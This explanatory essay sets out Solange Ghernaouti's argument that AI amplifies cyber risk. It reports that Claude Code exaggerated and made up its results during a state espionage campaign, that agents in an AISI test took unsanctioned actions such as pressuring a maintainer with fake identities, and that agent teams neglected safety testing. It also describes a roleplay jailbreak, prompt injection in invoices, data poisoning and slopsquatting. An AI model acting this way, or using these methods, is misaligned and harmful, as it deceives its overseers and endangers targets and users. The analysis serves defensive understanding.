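# Solange Ghernaouti on artificial intelligence as an amplifier of cyber risk

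## Who Solange Ghernaouti is and how she understands cyber risk

Solange Ghernaouti is a Swiss-French computer scientist and honorary professor at the University of Lausanne. She specializes in cybersecurity, the protection of computers, networks and data against attack and failure. She earned a doctorate in computer science from Pierre and Marie Curie University in Paris in 1986, and in 1987 became the first woman professor at HEC, Lausanne's business faculty. She founded and directs the Swiss Cybersecurity Advisory and Research Group. She thinks artificial intelligence increases cyber risk because attackers and forgers use it, it adds systems that nobody can fully check, and vendors sell it as a remedy for problems it doesn't solve.

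Her textbook *Cybersécurité* first came out from the French publisher Dunod in 2006 as *Sécurité informatique et réseaux* and is now in its eighth edition. It covers cryptography, firewalls and wireless networks as well as crime, governance and crisis planning, and she treats computer security as a matter of management first and technique second. She has a professional stake in that view, as co-founder of the Geneva company Digital Risk Management & Security. Since 2018 she has also blogged on the website of the Swiss newspaper *Le Temps* about cybersecurity and the effects of digital technology and AI on society. A June 2020 post about the Swiss contact-tracing app was titled "SwissCovid ou GAFAMCovid ?" (GAFAM is the French acronym for Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft).

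### The record of her views on AI

The seventh edition of Ghernaouti's textbook *Cybersécurité* (2022) mentions AI in passing in its opening chapter, as a service that a few giant suppliers provide, a set of defensive techniques that learn from activity logs, and a coming generation of products for which a country needs control of its data. She then published a second textbook, *Cybercriminalité* (2023), and Dunod's page for it lists AI and crypto-assets among the developments in computer crime that the book covers. Booksellers' description of the eighth edition of *Cybersécurité* (2025) mentions governance, standards and vulnerability assessment, but not AI.

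Her fullest statements are two talks in the Lundi de la cybersécurité, a free monthly series of online lectures in French. She spoke about cybersecurity and AI in general on 23 October 2023, and about agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks themselves with software tools and outside data, on 16 February 2026. Master's students wrote the reports on both talks, Veron (2023) in *Cybersécurité et intelligence artificielle* and Al Mohaize (2026) in *Penser la cybersécurité à l'heure de l'IA agentique*.

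Both students paraphrase her. Veron evidently wrote down what was said aloud, since the genetics company 23andMe appears as "Twenty Three and Me". Al Mohaize puts only one phrase of hers in quotation marks and often writes that "we" arrive at a conclusion, which makes it hard to tell her ideas from the student's.

Ghernaouti's slides for the 2023 lecture, *Cybersécurité & Intelligence artificielle*, confirm most of the themes that Veron reports, though often more tentatively. On one slide, she asks whether digital products are black boxes, systems whose users cannot inspect how they reach their results. Veron presents this as a fact, and Ghernaouti may well have stated it as one in the lecture.

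Ghernaouti wrote an abstract of her 2026 lecture for the invitation, Lundi de la cybersécurité's *Penser la cybersécurité à l'heure des IA agentiques*. In it she promises a way to understand both the risks of agentic AI and its contributions to the security of organisations. Al Mohaize records a great deal about the risks and almost nothing about the contributions, so the report may make her sound more one-sided than she was. The organisers put her slides and a video of the talk online and linked to them in the next month's newsletter, Lundi de la cybersécurité's *Cyber & AI à l'horizon 2030* (2026).

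Another limit is that the lectures offer a way of thinking about risk but very few measurements. An audience member in 2023 asked for scientific sources supporting her views. According to Veron, she answered that such work exists and that other researchers agree with her, but that it is hard to fund, partly because the money often comes from the dominant technology companies. Veron's report names no study, though the slides end with several pages of books for further reading.

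### What counts as security, and what counts as risk

Ghernaouti's 2022 textbook gives the usual definitions of the three classic aims of information security. Availability means that a service is running and that authorised users can reach it within an acceptable time, which requires spare capacity, duplicate equipment and maintenance. Integrity means that nobody has maliciously or accidentally changed or destroyed equipment, data or processing without the owner's knowledge. Confidentiality is protection against unauthorised disclosure. An organisation secures it by controlling who may read the data and by encrypting them so that a thief cannot read them.

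Integrity in this sense is narrower than accuracy. A hospital database can be full of wrong entries and still have perfect integrity if nobody has tampered with it. When a listener asked in 2023 whether cybersecurity could ensure data quality, Ghernaouti said that it could not do so alone, because protection starts from whatever data the organisation has collected. She added that standards for data quality had received less attention than standards for security. The gap matters for AI because securing bad training data does not prevent it from producing a bad model.

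A system's attack surface is all the points at which someone can attack it. Every new connection, account or device adds to it. In Veron's account, Ghernaouti's view is that the more one connects, the more vulnerable one becomes.

Risk needs more care. Practitioners often write it as a product:

risk = threat × vulnerability × impact

A threat is a possible source of harm, such as a criminal group. A vulnerability is a weakness that the threat can exploit, and impact is the damage that follows. Multiplying the three gives a rough measure of risk, which is zero if any factor is zero. For example, a flaw that no attacker can reach poses no risk, and neither does the theft of worthless data.

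In her opening chapter, Ghernaouti uses a similar formula. A risk exists when there are both threats and vulnerabilities, and an organisation ranks it by combining likelihood with severity. Her likelihood scale has four steps, from "should not happen" to "will happen", and her severity scale has three. A moderately harmful event that is quite likely deserves more worry than a disaster with a tiny chance of occurring or a near-certain nuisance such as ordinary spam.

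She adds that threats that are mild individually can become extremely damaging in combination, so ranking them one by one is not enough. The analyst also has to think through scenarios in which they interact. She also holds that a digital environment is only as secure as its weakest component. These two ideas suggest why she distrusts growth for its own sake, since a system with more parts has more potential weak points and many more ways for threats to combine.

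### Layers, suppliers and subcontractors

In the 2023 lecture, Ghernaouti described digital infrastructure as three layers, which her slides set beside the three aims of security. The bottom layer is hardware, where the issue is who controls a device's manufacture and the rest of its life cycle. Connected objects make this harder because people can operate them remotely. The middle layer is software and services, which are also open to cyberattack. The top layer is information, the data that people and organisations use through the other two layers, with its problems of mass collection, overabundance and invented content.

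A measure that works in one layer can fail because of another. In an example from the Ghernaouti textbook, encrypting data in transit is of little use if intruders can read the data on a badly secured machine at either end. Veron reports the claim that the information layer seems to be largely in the hands of malicious actors. The slide contains only the question of whether cybersecurity controls this layer, and Veron's report provides no evidence for the much stronger claim.

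In Ghernaouti's account, users can rarely control all three layers themselves. Over several decades, a decentralised network became a centralised one, in which a handful of platforms, often foreign, distribute, transmit, process and store the data, so customers lost control of both their data and their security. They pay what she regards as rent for access to their own files, at prices the supplier sets, and foreign law may apply to the contents. The supplier's first interest is profit, which may not coincide with the customer's safety. She argues in one of her slides that demanding people's trust in digital technology diverts attention while an industry grows and imposes new uses too fast for anyone to secure them.

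In the formula, concentration mainly raises impact, because a failure at a large supplier affects everyone who relies on it. Ghernaouti drew this conclusion herself in 2023, when she suggested rethinking how systems connect to spread the risk of keeping so much data with cloud companies. But a small firm that hands its email to a large supplier may get better protection than it could provide itself, so dependence does not always lower security. Ghernaouti conceded part of this when a listener asked about a French "sovereign" service for generative AI. She said that keeping models and data at home can work if the organisation has the skills to build and maintain them (many do not).

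A customer can see its dependence on a supplier because it knows the supplier's name. What she calls interdependence is harder to see. A company hires a contractor, the contractor hires others, and a leak or an attack at the far end of the chain exposes people who have never heard of the firm responsible. She also uses the word for infrastructure. Her 2023 slides include the lines, in translation, "no digital, no electricity" and "no electricity, no digital", since power grids and computers depend on each other. Water supply and hospitals appear on the following pages. Mild threats combine into serious ones in such loops, and no single organisation can assess the whole loop from its own position.

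### When more technology makes things worse

According to Veron, Ghernaouti says that the race to solve security problems with technology can make the situation worse by adding complexity, and that managing risk as a whole should replace it.

The reasoning is probably that a security product is itself software. It needs a supplier, updates, correct settings and usually wide access to the systems it guards, so each product adds attack surface and another dependency. In her textbook, Ghernaouti calls this problem the recursiveness of security, meaning that the protections need protecting too. She also makes the claim more cautiously there, writing that a disorderly spread of tools, outside any continuous management process, can only hamper use, burden operations or slow a system down without giving it the protection it needs.

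On the cautious version, the fault lies with bad management and a well-run organisation can gain by adding tools, whereas on the broader one, complexity does harm even under good managers. The broader version rests on Veron's paraphrase, which hedges it with "can", and does not appear in the 2023 slides. Ghernaouti does not reject technical measures. Her textbook devotes hundreds of pages to them, and that same evening she urged investment in encryption, including new methods designed to withstand quantum computers. She gives a reason to ask whether a given tool removes more risk than its complexity adds, but no method for calculating the answer.

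### Where "amplifier" comes from

"Amplifier" is a label for Ghernaouti's position, not a quotation. The word does not appear in both students' reports or in the 2023 slides. In her 2026 abstract, she approaches AI from the angle of "la génération de risques complexes" (the generation of complex risks), which suggests new risks as much as larger old ones. Al Mohaize does use the phrase "facteurs aggravants" (aggravating factors), but for features that make AI itself powerful and dangerous: it is everywhere, always on and invisible, and it gathers data on a massive scale for uses people have not consented to. The closest wording to "amplifier" is the one phrase Al Mohaize quotes directly, Ghernaouti's remark that agentic AI, "c'est plus d'IA dans l'IA" (it is more AI inside AI). The report describes the result as more complexity, more risk and more dependence.

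That sentence applies the 2023 framework to a new case. AI deepens dependence on suppliers because few companies can build the strongest models, and she had already asked in her slides who controls computing power and data collection. Letting AI agents call on outside services and on each other lengthens an organisation's chains of interdependence. Ordinary digital products were already hard to check from end to end, and programs whose makers cannot fully explain their results are harder still. On her account, AI enlarges weaknesses that organisations had already failed to control, so "amplifier" is a fair summary, although the word is not hers.

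The framework predicts the direction of AI's effect on cyber risk but not its size. Much the same argument would apply to cloud computing or connected household devices, so it cannot show by itself that AI is a special case. The framework also allows for a result that she plays down, in which AI increases the threat by helping criminals while reducing vulnerability, if defenders use it to find and repair flaws first. Which effect is larger depends on what attackers and defenders do with AI.

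## AI in the hands of attackers: automated attacks, deepfakes and fraud

Ghernaouti spoke about computer crime long before criminals had generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or computer code on request. The caption of *Cybercrime*, a 2013 Avis d'experts broadcast interview with her, repeats a claim that cybercrime already earned more than the drug trade. In the opening pages of her 2023 textbook *Cybercriminalité*, she argues that digital technology makes new crimes possible and improves "la performance criminelle", the efficiency with which criminals commit old ones. She lists four ways to commit a cybercrime: exploiting the weaknesses of systems or people, breaking in by force, using someone else's login details, and deceiving people or machines.

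AI could help with all four, but Ghernaouti seems to connect it most closely with deception. The book has a section on how AI makes it easier to go from intending a crime to committing it, which comes straight after one on the art of manipulation.

### Code and information as weapons

In a slide from her 2023 lecture, Ghernaouti asked whether code and information are weapons of mass destruction. Veron reports her reasoning that attackers can use code to destroy systems and information to sway opinion. Ghernaouti also said that perception and influence now matter more than facts, and that this kind of influence has become inseparable from AI.

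"Mass destruction" is a strong phrase, even as a question. An attack on a hospital or a power grid can clearly cause physical harm, but the damage from false information is much harder to establish. *La menace des deepfakes* (2026), a public brochure from the Swiss crime prevention service, Prévention Suisse de la Criminalité, gives a 2022 video of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, as an example of a deepfake, an AI-made imitation of a real person. In the video, the fake Zelensky told his soldiers to lay down their arms. Viewers quickly saw through it, so the video shows that propagandists want to use deepfakes this way but is weaker evidence that they can do so successfully.

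On another slide, Ghernaouti groups deepfakes with "post-vérité" (post-truth) and a "culture du faux" (culture of the fake), and asks how anyone can tell true from false. Once anybody can fake a recording, genuine recordings also become weaker evidence, and a person caught on tape can claim that the tape is fake.

Ghernaouti's known statements on automated attacks and AI-written phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) are few and brief. Al Mohaize's report on her 2026 lecture deals with the risks to organisations that use AI agents and hardly mentions attackers. The warning in the Lundi de la cybersécurité invitation that criminals will use such agents comes from the host, Gérard Peliks, not from Ghernaouti. Details of how AI helps fraudsters have to come from regulators and security agencies.

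### How AI changes the arithmetic of fraud

A fraudster who writes every message by hand can deal with only a limited number of victims. According to ALIA (2026), Luxembourg's media regulator, fraudsters can now translate messages without errors, send them on a large scale and generate personalised replies automatically. The automatic replies probably save the most work in romance scams, where the fraudster may have to keep up a conversation for weeks.

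Criminals can buy AI tools cheaply. The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, found in *L'IA générative face aux attaques informatiques* (2026) that they were buying deepfake services for a few tens of dollars and chatbots without the usual safety limits for about a hundred dollars a month.

AI also helps fraudsters tailor scams to their victims. ALIA describes how they can gather a victim's details from public profiles and turn them into a conversation script. Clumsy language used to give many scams away, but a gang can now write to a Swiss pensioner in correct German, French or Italian without speaking any of these languages.

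Fraudsters can imitate voices and faces too. The European Union's banking authority warns consumers about AI-made voices and videos that mimic their banker, friends or family (EBA, 2026). In the best-known case, in 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering company Arup joined a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues and sent the fraudsters about 23 million euros, by ALIA's figure.

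Well before the Hong Kong case, criminals were posing as company bosses and ordering urgent payments, a scheme known as CEO fraud. An employee who doubted an email could check by talking to the boss, but the Hong Kong gang made that precaution useless. Touradj Ebrahimi, a signal-processing specialist at the Swiss university EPFL, said on the government's small-business portal, kmu.admin.ch, that seeing or hearing someone no longer proves that one is communicating with them. The gang's method was new, and a single case, however large, can't show how often it works.

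These changes can add up to much larger losses because they multiply:

total losses = attempts × success rate × average loss

The numbers below are invented, purely as an illustration.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Cost per message | 1 franc | 0.10 francs |
| Share of recipients who pay | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Victims | 10 | 150 |
| Total losses at 2,000 francs per victim | 20,000 francs | 300,000 francs |

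The gang sends five times as many messages and each is three times as likely to work, so victims' losses rise fifteenfold, while the gang's costs fall from 10,000 to 5,000 francs. A message is profitable when sending it costs less than the success rate times the sum stolen. To break even, the gang needs to take at least 1,000 francs from each victim without AI but only about 33 with it, so it can now make money from people with very little to steal.

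However, if people grow warier and only 0.02% of them pay, 50,000 messages produce the same ten victims as before. Whether AI increases fraud or only the number of messages depends heavily on the success rate, and good data on that are scarce.

ANSSI's director, Vincent Strubel, has reportedly said that AI makes attacks that often used to fail succeed almost every time, but does not make new kinds of attack possible. The remark is third-hand, because an executive who sells detection software repeated it, and Le Fil IA's *Le dirigeant de Glimps juge que l'IA rend les cyberattaques quasi certaines* (2026), a machine-written summary that includes no figures, then reported the executive's account.

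### Fewer reports in Switzerland, more personal attacks

Incident reports from Switzerland, Ghernaouti's own country, offer a partial test of her argument. The Swiss National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a federal office, collects voluntary reports of cyber incidents from the public and from companies. It received 35,727 in the first half of 2025 (*Semi-Annual Report 2025/1*) and 29,006 in the second half (*Semi-Annual Report 2025/2*, 2026). In the first half of 2026 it received 27,128, 24% fewer than a year earlier (*Semi-Annual Report 2026/1*, 2026).

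Over the same months, publications attributed a growing role to AI. A January review of the 2025 reports, save.ch's *More targeted, more complex, more sophisticated* (2026), called AI "not yet as dominant as one might expect". It mentioned adverts for fraudulent investments in which well-known politicians appeared to give interviews, and the first cases of blackmail with AI-made compromising images. In March, NCSC's *Cyberthreat level remains high* (2026) said that attackers used AI in some cases to tailor their attacks. By August, the NCSC wrote that they were doing so "systematically".

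Most of the fall in reports seems to come from one rather crude scheme, in which callers pretend to be the police or another authority, so it is not evidence that AI reduces fraud. Such calls made up 26% of just under 65,000 reports in 2025, or roughly 1,400 a month, according to save.ch. In the first half of 2026, the office received a little over 400 reports a month about callers posing as officials with a Swiss number, according to a government release on Berufsbildung Schweiz. If the two counts cover the same kind of call, these reports fell by about 6,000 per half-year, compared with a total fall of 8,600.

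Reports of these calls then dropped below 100 in July, after Switzerland extended a rule against faked caller numbers to mobile numbers, according to ICTjournal's *Les cybermenaces continuent de peser sur la Suisse* (2026). The change came too late to affect the half-year figures, but it altered the number of reports more visibly in one month than AI had in a year.

CEO fraud fits Ghernaouti's account better, because research on the victim and a convincing imitation make it more likely to succeed. Reports rose from 487 to 719 in 2024, according to *Cross-border cyberthreats require international solutions* (2025), and then to 970 in 2025, nearly doubling in two years. But the totals don't separate cases that involved AI from those that didn't. In the first half of 2026, the NCSC saw no major CEO-fraud campaigns against schools, local authorities or churches. There were 79 cases of ransomware,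 malicious software that locks up data until the victim pays, the same number as in the previous half-year.

The number of reports also depends on what people notice. A convincing scam may produce fewer reports than a badly written one sent to a thousand people, because it reaches fewer people and some of them never realise what happened. Police figures have risen while reports have fallen. *Cybercrime in Switzerland*, from the Swiss academy of engineering sciences (SATW), gives almost 40,000 recorded cases of cyber fraud in 2025 and a fivefold rise in phishing since 2021. That period began before generative AI was widely used, so AI can't explain the whole rise. The Swiss evidence that fraud has become more personal and credible is good, but the evidence that AI has increased fraud overall is weak. Figures for money lost per attempt would be more useful than counts of reports or police cases.

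### What ANSSI had seen by early 2026

AI can help attackers who break into computer systems to do research, write code and sort stolen data, and ANSSI found examples of each in its February 2026 review. Hackers linked to Iran reportedly used Google's Gemini to gather information on experts and organisations, and the North Korean group Lazarus used generative AI to invent companies and employees on social networks. Ukraine's cyberdefence service said that Russian operators had used AI to search stolen data in bulk. Google reported that at least twenty groups linked to China, ten to Iran, nine to North Korea and three to Russia had used Gemini in 2023 and 2024.

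ANSSI thinks AI helps attackers of all skill levels work faster and therefore on a larger scale. Beginners can learn from it by asking technical questions, while experts use it as one more general-purpose tool to write deceptive messages in several languages, research targets or produce code that is harder to trace to them. This supports the idea that AI amplifies cyber risk, though the agency doesn't quantify the effect.

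The agency knew of no AI-assisted cyberattack on a French target, and it had not itself identified any AI system that could carry out every stage of an attack alone. There was also no proven case of attackers exploiting a zero-day (a software flaw for which the maker has not yet issued a fix) that generative AI had discovered.

The first of these statements is a little odd, because ANSSI also describes finding several websites that seemed to be AI-made and that attackers used to spread malware or profile visitors. Perhaps ANSSI could not tie them to an attack on a particular French victim. It admits that attackers' progress is difficult to judge from their contact with targets. The recipient of a phishing email doesn't see the program that wrote it, so "we know of no case" is fairly weak evidence that there were none.

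The agency's doubts about AI and zero-days are now outdated. They rested partly on research from July 2025, and by June 2026 the French AI and Digital Council's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) discussed Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model known for finding and exploiting software flaws. Attackers now exploit published flaws almost 70 times sooner than in 2018, according to Saillofest's *L’IA fait changer d’échelle les menaces cyber* (2026).

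ANSSI considered it plausible that skilled attackers would automate all or nearly all of an attack in the short or medium term. Britain's cybersecurity agency also thinks AI could change the scale of attacks, and *Cyberattaques* (Dinoo, 2026) reports fears of a new wave by 2028.

### The espionage campaign run through Claude Code

One group had already come close to fully automating its attacks. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that spies had used its programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. The targets included large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002.

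The operators got around Claude's safety training by pretending to be a cybersecurity firm testing its clients' defences, according to the law firm Paul Weiss in *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*. Claude then did 80 to 90% of the work. It looked for weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords and sorted the data it found, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. Anthropic, quoted in Piscitello's *AI-orchestrated cyberespionage campaign*, calls this the first documented case of agentic AI gaining access to confirmed high-value targets for intelligence collection.

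Only a small number of the break-in attempts succeeded. Anthropic also found that Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims. The group relied mainly on ordinary, widely available hacking tools. The attacks are consistent with ANSSI's statement about fully autonomous attacks, since people were still involved, but they came much closer to full autonomy than the statement might suggest.

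This campaign is the clearest case of amplification, because the methods were familiar and AI saved a lot of labour. If AI does 80 to 90% of the work, the same team could in principle run five to ten times as many operations, though checking Claude's false reports would reduce that number. In terms of the fraud example, the campaign is strong evidence that AI raises the number of attempts, but not much evidence about their success rate.

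It also complicates Ghernaouti's objection to concentrating digital services in a few large companies. The spies depended on one such company, Anthropic, which could therefore notice them, study what they were doing and close their accounts. No supplier can do this to attackers who run a downloadable model on their own machines.

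## AI systems as targets and as sources of new weaknesses

An organisation that installs AI takes on new risks even if no criminal uses AI against it. Ghernaouti spends much of her February 2026 lecture on these risks. She concentrates on agents because they can act on a company's systems, whereas a simple chatbot only answers questions. According to *Les intelligences artificielles à l’heure de la vague agentique* (2026), a note from the French AI and Digital Council (CIANum), the press has promised in its headlines agents that book restaurants and pay for shopping. In a company, an agent might read incoming invoices, look up the suppliers in a database and prepare the payments.

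### The argument of the lecture

Ghernaouti starts from the view that AI products are not secure as built, so someone has to add protection afterwards. According to Al Mohaize, Ghernaouti asks who will pay for it.

Agents make protection harder because the model inside an agent is a black box, and the agent may call on other black-box agents and on websites and databases outside the company. Ghernaouti calls this "more AI inside AI". If the invoice agent pays the wrong account, the fault could lie in the model, the supplier database, the invoice or a second agent that summarised it, and an auditor may be unable to tell which.

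Ghernaouti says that delegation, outsourcing and shadow AI make AI harder to check. Shadow AI means the tools that staff use at work without the organisation's knowledge or approval, so an auditor may not know they exist. She says everyone knows who will bear the financial liability, but not who should do the controlling and verifying. She also says that executives now carry out AI's orders, though Al Mohaize gives no example.

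Shadow AI is common. According to *La minute de l'expert* from Microsoft, which sells software for controlling unauthorised AI tools, 69% of security managers have noticed staff using such tools. Staff can also leak secrets without using an AI agent. ANSSI cites Samsung employees who disclosed sensitive information about semiconductor technology through their ChatGPT accounts in 2023. Criminals also used password-stealing software to take over more than 100,000 ChatGPT accounts in 2022 and 2023, and resold them.

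Her argument centres on integrity. She says security specialists can protect confidentiality with encryption and authentication, and availability with redundancy, but don't know how to control the integrity of an AI system. They can check an ordinary file by computing a short digital fingerprint and comparing it with an earlier one, since any change to the file alters the fingerprint. The same check works on a model file, but it shows only that nobody has changed the model since its maker released it, and the training data may already have been corrupt by then. She adds that AI systems can draw on corrupted data and other corrupted systems, and that using them spreads the corruption.

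This idea of integrity is wider than her textbook's, which only rules out tampering and damage. A model that faithfully learned false statements from the web would still meet the textbook's definition.

She also objects to calling an AI system's confident false answers "hallucinations", because she considers them a normal result of the model's design. A company that adopts the model can neither see nor change that design, so she concludes that no company using AI can control all its risks. That is true, but the same applies to any company that employs people or buys electricity. Managers need to know how large the remaining risk is, and she does not estimate it in the lecture.

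### Poisoned data and hidden instructions

ANSSI's February 2026 review describes how attackers could reach a generative AI system while its maker is training it, while someone is building it into other software, or while it is answering a query.

In data poisoning, an attacker plants false or malicious documents where a model's maker will collect them for training, so that the model learns a wrong answer or a hidden reaction to a particular phrase. ANSSI cites research in which about 250 malicious documents were enough to poison a model, however much other data it learned from. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which did this work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, said in October 2025 that poisoning may be easier than people had believed.

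ANSSI had heard of no poisoning incidents. That is only mildly reassuring, because the victim of a well-hidden poisoning would not know to report it. The agency also warns that poisoning can happen without an attacker, when false AI-generated content spreads online and ends up in the training data of later models.

Prompt injection happens when the system is in use. A language model receives its instructions and the material it has to work on as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. A fraudster could therefore send an invoice containing an instruction to replace the supplier's bank details, written in white letters on a white background. A clerk wouldn't see the instruction, but the AI agent processing the invoice might follow it. The fraudster doesn't need a password or a flaw in the company's other software.

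Attackers can also exploit the software around a model. Some freely available models for writing code are malicious and can install a backdoor, a hidden way into the user's computer, as soon as they are downloaded. Poorly secured connectors between a model and outside tools give attackers more ways in. ANSSI also describes "slopsquatting", in which attackers collect the names of nonexistent software packages that AI systems have hallucinated and publish malicious packages under those names. A programmer who follows the AI's advice then installs the malicious package.

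These attacks suggest that Ghernaouti is too optimistic about confidentiality. Encryption keeps a thief from reading the supplier database, but the invoice agent has to read it to do its work, and a hidden instruction could make the agent send the contents to a stranger. *Sécurité des agents IA* (Dora, 2026) cites the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who collected real exploits and demonstrations in which prompt injection compromised confidentiality, integrity and availability.

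In his slides for a May 2026 talk, Dora also says that AI has had many incidents but few attackers. He compares this with the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen aliens in a universe that should contain many. In terms of the usual risk formula, vulnerability has grown faster than the threat. The threat could catch up quickly, since the weaknesses already exist and criminals only need a reason to use them.

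### Faults along a chain of agents

Ghernaouti's claim that more AI inside AI means more risk has a simple arithmetical side. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the invoice agent and its helpers go through ten steps, each of them sound 99% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten are sound is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904, or about 90%.

About one run in ten then contains a fault, although each part looks almost perfect when tested alone. With a hundred steps, the chance of a run without a fault falls to about 37%.

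Independence means that a fault at one step doesn't change the chance of a fault at another. Agents that run on the same model probably aren't independent, since whatever causes one to fail may cause them all to fail. Ghernaouti warns of a digital monoculture, in which a few states and powerful companies dictate a single way of making AI. If all ten steps always failed together, the whole chain would work 99% of the time, which is better than under independence, but when it failed, no working step would be left to detect the fault. The calculation also ignores that later steps can sometimes correct earlier mistakes.

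The 99% figure also doesn't account for attackers, because it describes ordinary invoices. A fraudster who finds an invoice that triggers the fault can send it repeatedly, so a reliability figure from everyday work is a poor guide to how well a chain would withstand an attack.

### Does zero trust fit AI?

According to Al Mohaize, Ghernaouti calls AI incompatible by design with zero trust, because nobody can trust the mass of data that goes into a model, some of which may be corrupt.

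But the US standards institute NIST defines zero trust as a rule about access. The system trusts no user, device or program by default and checks each request. It assumes that any of them may be corrupt, so doubtful training data are a reason to apply zero trust to AI. The company can let the invoice agent read invoices and prepare payments but deny it access to the payroll files, whatever the reason for the request.

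The industry is moving in this direction. Microsoft describes an emerging consensus that companies should treat agents as identities, like human users or critical machine accounts. It also reports that NIST launched an initiative in February 2026 to set open standards for agents' identity, reliability and security. Mirhom, in *La minute de l'expert*, describes a Microsoft product that gives each agent its own identity, a named person responsible for it and only the access it needs. This would also help answer Ghernaouti's question about who should exercise control, at least for agents the company knows about. The administrative load could be heavy, since a firm with 50,000 users and four agents per user would have 200,000 more identities to manage.

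Ghernaouti's worry still applies in another form. Access control checks which agent is making a request and what it may do, but not whether somebody has tricked it. If the invoice agent is allowed to change bank details, a hidden instruction to change them will pass every check, because the agent's identity and permissions are genuine. Zero trust can limit the damage a corrupted agent does, but it can't reveal the corruption. In its *Agent Integrity Framework*, the security company Proofpoint calls the manipulation of agents the main challenge. It says that companies can detect injected instructions but have no conceptual basis for deciding whether an agent has acted with integrity from the user's intention to the final result. Proofpoint is promoting its own framework, but its point is very close to what Ghernaouti says about integrity.

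### Normal behaviour, but not a fixed amount of it

Ghernaouti is right that hallucination is normal in one sense, because a language model produces likely continuations of a text, and the same process yields both true and false statements. How much a model guesses also depends partly on what its makers reward, so scoring can make hallucination worse. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. If the test instead subtracts a point for a wrong answer, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more likely than not to be right.

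Hallucination rates differ widely between models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and calculates this rate by dividing the number of wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. In autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). In April, on an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis measured rates of 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 36% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

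The 86% rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model doesn't answer correctly, not among all its answers. If two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, a model with an 86% rate answers 344 of the remaining 400 wrongly, while a model with a 4% rate answers 16 wrongly and mostly admits that it doesn't know the rest.

Knowing more facts does not solve the problem either. In the April test, GPT-5.5 also had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a hallucination rate of 50% at the time. The testing firm has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the April and autumn figures are not strictly comparable, but the fall from 50% to 4% between two Google models is probably too large for that change to explain.

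So a company can't redesign a model, but it can choose one that guesses far less, which gives it more control than Ghernaouti suggests. The test measures only factual recall, not how often an agent takes a wrong action, such as paying an invoice twice.

### Who is responsible in a team of agents

A listener asked Ghernaouti how to organise responsibility and traceability among agents and stop failures from cascading between them. She answered that "we" don't know how to do this today. Another listener asked whether some ways of arranging agents were more dangerous than others, and she had no answer to that either.

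Nine months later, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) provided a partial answer. It compared single agents with teams that ran on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to decide how much to prioritize safety over cost. In the team version, a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents.

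The teams' programs missed more sepsis cases than those of single agents. The share caught was 59 percentage points lower with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, about 35 points lower with two other models, and lower by 5 points or less with the remaining two. Diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others, seems to have caused much of the gap. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and less likely to repair it when they saw that it was missing patients. These behaviours accounted statistically for 84% of the gap.

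Neither having the agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked well with three of the five models. Combining a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager was the most dependable remedy. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, this combination brought teams close to single agents with four of the five models. Diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap on that task, though.

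The experiment supports Ghernaouti in one respect, since good behaviour by a single agent did not guarantee good behaviour by a team. It also shows that people can learn to govern interactions between agents, here with the kind of organisational remedy she favours. But all five models came from Anthropic, every agent was cooperative, and nobody was trying to corrupt the team. In a real company, a safety lead that can change any file would be an obvious target for prompt injection, so a remedy that works against carelessness might make an attack worse.

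### How much autonomy to give an agent

Ghernaouti advises organisations to reconsider how much autonomy and integration they give their agents, that is, what an agent may do without asking and how many other systems it can reach.

An incident in July 2026 shows why both matter. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test. The worst was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project by using fake identities to press its maintainer for approval. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters against misuse. They found no resulting harm.

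The invoice agent could be less integrated, with no access to payroll or the open internet, and less autonomous, with a person approving every change of bank details. Suppose 20 of 1,000 invoices a month involved such a change. A person would have to check those 20, and the white-on-white instruction would no longer be enough to redirect a payment. Approving all 1,000 by hand would use up most of the time the agent saves. The Ministère de l’Économie du Québec describes the same dilemma in *Quelle autonomie accorder aux agents d’intelligence artificielle?*, where too much supervision limits what agents can achieve and too little puts a company's reputation and finances at risk.

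The advice is in tension with her claim that partitioning, monitoring and control no longer suit the situation AI has created, since cutting an agent off from systems it doesn't need is a form of partitioning. ANSSI still thinks strict partitioning matters, because without it an attacker who compromises an AI system could reach the data it handles and the systems connected to it.

Ghernaouti also thinks companies should consider these weaknesses before they buy anything. When a listener asked what she would tell a firm using AI to digitise its services, she said the firm should consider what it loses by using AI and what it could do differently without it.

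## Why she doubts AI as a defence, and what she proposes instead

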